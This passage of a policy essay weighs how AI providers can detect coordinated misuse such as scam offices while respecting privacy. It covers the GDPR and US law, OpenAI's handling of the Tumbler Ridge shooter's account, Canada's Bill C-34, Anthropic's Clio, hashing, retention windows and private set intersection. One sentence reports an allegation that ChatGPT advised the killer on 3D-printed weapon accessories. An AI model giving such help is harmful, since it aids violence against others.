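Both designs work best when the customer is honest. If a thief uses a bank's API key, the bank's security team can read the alert, check its own logs and cancel the key. But the studio behind the deceptive dating apps would have received an alert about its own activity. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI at least gets a signal it can act on, but its investigators could not read the personas' instructions unless the studio agreed to share them. Anthropic's design sends flags to the customer's staff and does not require Anthropic's staff to review them.

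Who qualifies therefore matters. Large banks are regulated, have reputations to protect, and are unlikely to be fronts for romance scams. If providers extended the same terms to any small company with an API account, relays and scam offices would have good reason to apply.

Comparing customers is also harder when each holds its own records. A monitor may find ten accounts at one company following the same script but could miss two shell companies that follow it and store their records separately. A provider could compare coded features instead of text, though neither announcement says whether the systems will do this.

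### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows monitoring for misuse but requires a justification for each part. Its data minimisation principle limits a company to processing the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A related principle limits how long the company can keep data in a form that identifies people. A provider that wants to store prompts for 30 days should be able to explain why seven days would not be enough, for instance by showing how long it took for the first link to appear in confirmed operations.

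Under the GDPR, the most likely legal basis for monitoring consumer accounts is legitimate interests. The company must have a legitimate purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the customer's interests do not outweigh its own. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so the first condition is easy to meet. The other two are harder to meet when nearly everyone in the database is innocent. People also discuss their health, religion, politics and sex lives with chatbots, and processing that information requires an additional legal ground.

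Business accounts raise a different problem because the customer usually decides why and how to process the data, and the provider follows its instructions. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) includes monitoring for platform abuse among the services OpenAI performs in that role. Checking one customer's traffic fits that role better than comparing traffic from two rival companies when neither has asked for the comparison.

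The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions when a contract requires them, when the law authorises them or when the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can demand human review and contest the result. Losing an account needed for work might count as a significant effect, but losing a chatbot used for recipes probably would not.

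A token human check does not exempt a decision from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. An AI provider whose investigators approve nearly every ban that a risk score recommends could face the objection that its bans are automated too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening these rules and several others in the GDPR.

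### What American law permits

The main US federal rule on disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. With some exceptions, it bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing the contents. The act predates today's chatbots, and it is unclear how fully it covers conversations with them.

Where the act applies, police generally need a warrant to make a company hand over recent messages, and companies commonly insist on one for older messages too. A subpoena can be enough for basic details such as a customer's name and method of payment. A company may volunteer messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. It may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, an exception that would apply more clearly to a stolen API key than to a stranger's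 loss of savings.

The act defines a government body as an American one, so the emergency exception does not clearly cover reports to foreign police. The company may have to rely on something else, such as the user's consent given in the terms of service.

None of these exceptions requires a company to report anything. A separate federal law does require providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, although they do not have to search for it. Because of that reporting duty, even zero-retention services keep suspicious images.

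### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

The question of when a provider should report a user arose most seriously in a case involving one person rather than a hybrid operation. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that broke the company's rules, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

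In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company did not alert the police because its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm campaigning on the case, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. It also cites OpenAI's concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

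O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI may now consider a user an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time, and it would have referred the account under the new rules. This seems a clear improvement, since few people would describe a complete plan to a chatbot.

The killer also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public. Its system for recognising banned users who return had missed it. In November, Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had given the killer advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If those conversations took place on the second account, linking it to the banned account might have given OpenAI another chance to act, with stronger evidence.

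Diab opposes a legal duty to report. Chatbots receive a lot of violent language from novelists, gamers and people who are venting, and a company sees only fragments of their lives. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew about the killer's mental-health crises and had once seized guns from the home. Diab takes this as evidence that professionals were better placed than OpenAI to judge the danger. The same facts also suggest that a report could have been useful, because the police had context that OpenAI lacked.

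Providers could report too many users, though. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and it reports 90 of those 100 along with 0.01% of everyone else. The police would receive about 10,090 reports, fewer than 1% of them about a planned attack. Careful human review would raise that proportion, but reviewers would have to read many more private conversations.

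Courts have not decided whether American law requires a warning. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California in September, relying on a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist whose patient posed a danger to someone else. No court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company, and the allegations about what OpenAI's staff concluded remain untested (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

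British Columbia's independent privacy commissioner is investigating how OpenAI uses personal information, including in its chatbot's responses. The commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its practices and its dealings with the killer in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

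Canada's federal government has proposed a middle course in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), under which a new commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression, and the bill would not require companies to search for harmful content. Companies would have to disclose their own criteria for contacting the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). The Parliament of Canada's record shows that the bill was at second reading in August.

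Critics expect the incentives in Bill C-34 to matter more than its wording. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more and report more to the police. The bill's suspicion standard is also lower than the "imminent and credible risk" in OpenAI's policy. Diab considers an independent body that would screen reports before they reached the police, like the one Canada uses for suspicious bank transactions. He thinks it would reduce overreporting but would still depend on companies scanning private conversations.

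A rule that allowed reports only in cases of physical danger would cover very few hybrid operations. The hypothetical scam office takes people's savings, but its accounts might not contain a single threatening message. For fraud, a provider could report an organisation once investigators had confirmed the links between accounts and found evidence of losses, leaving out customers connected only by a shared address. Evidence that a compound was holding workers captive would justify a faster report. Either way, the provider could send only the relevant messages instead of whole chat histories, and record who approved the decision.

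### Clio's summaries

Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, lets analysts study patterns of use without starting from individual conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model titles and describes each group. The system discards groups that represent too few users, and another automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The analyst sees something like "writing product descriptions for online shops" with a count beside it.

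Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse in this way. One cluster exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search rankings. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

Clio protects privacy less in safety investigations than in general research, because banning accounts requires knowing which ones a cluster of conversations came from. For these investigations, Anthropic keeps Clio's results linked to account identifiers and restricts who can see them. A model still has to process every conversation in the sample, so Clio reduces what people read more than what the company collects.

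The minimum group size keeps a customer with an unusual illness from appearing as a group of one, but it could also hide an operation of twelve scammers. Lowering the minimum would reveal more small operations and expose more customers like this one.

### Hashed identifiers

A provider can also link accounts by comparing hashes, the same kind of scrambled code that can serve as a safety identifier. Two accounts with the same phone number have the same hash, so analysts can see the match without seeing the number.

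Hashing a phone number does not make it anonymous. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can calculate billions of simple hashes a second. Someone who stole the list of hashes could hash every possible number and find the matches within a minute. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that only the provider knows, prevents this as long as the secret stays safe.

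The provider can still tell which account each code belongs to. Under the GDPR, coded data remains personal data for a company that can link it back to a person, so the rules on purpose and storage still apply. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025 that the same data might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Changing the secret every month prevents the codes from linking more than a month of activity, but it also stops the provider from matching an account opened in March with one opened in May.

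### Short retention, with longer holds for a few accounts

Deleting text after 30 days protects honest customers' privacy, but it also deletes evidence of slow operations. Suppose one worker in the scam office first writes to a victim on 1 March and a senior colleague takes over on 12 April. The victim's phone number appears in both workers' prompts, 42 days apart, so a provider that keeps text for 30 days never holds both prompts at once. Keeping text for 55 days, as the Gemini API does, would solve this, but the provider would also hold 83% more text from everyone else.

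A keyed hash of the phone number could bridge the gap without the text. But the provider would then be compiling coded lists of people its customers write about, most of whom would be ordinary friends and clients. It could compile them only from conversations that already looked suspicious.

Keeping data longer for flagged accounts is easier to justify than keeping it longer for everyone, provided the flag is reliable. In the earlier example of two detectors, a two-year hold after every flag from the first detector would preserve the histories of 11 honest accounts for each abusive one. If the provider waited for a second, independent signal, most of the histories it held would come from abusive accounts. A hold should also end when an investigator clears the account.

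### Matching between companies without exchanging lists

Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that can let two AI providers find which banned email addresses they have in common without showing each other the rest. In a simple version, both providers use the same public function to convert each address into a number h. Provider A raises each of its numbers to a secret power a, and provider B raises each of its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power.

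An address that both companies hold produces the same value for each, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, while an address that only one of them holds produces a value with no match. The companies do the arithmetic in a mathematical setting where recovering h from these values is infeasible, so the unmatched values reveal practically nothing except their number.

A dishonest participant could abuse this method by submitting millions of guessed addresses to find out which ones the other company had banned, so the companies would need to limit the size of each list and check where its entries came from. The method also finds only exact matches. It would catch a reused card but not a reworded prompt template, and an operator who buys new cards for each provider would escape it. A match also doesn't show whether the original ban was correct.

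### Access logs and outside audits

A provider that needs to store conversations can still control who reads them. Under Anthropic's policy for covered models, no employee can read retained text by default. A few approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Customers who manage their own encryption keys can limit access further.

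A log only discourages snooping if somebody checks it. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of entries and ask what flag led to each one, how much the reviewer read and whether the account turned out to be abusive. That would also show how many innocent people's conversations investigators open for each operation they find, a figure missing from the companies' threat reports. The auditor would have to see some private text to judge whether opening it was reasonable, so the sample should be small.

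Technical controls can reduce how much people have to trust the provider's staff. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, describes combining encryption with confidential computing, in which protected hardware processes data that the machine's own administrators cannot read. Remote attestation lets a customer verify which program is running on that hardware. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. Customers have to verify a monitor again each time the provider changes it, and a provider fighting scammers may need to change it every week.
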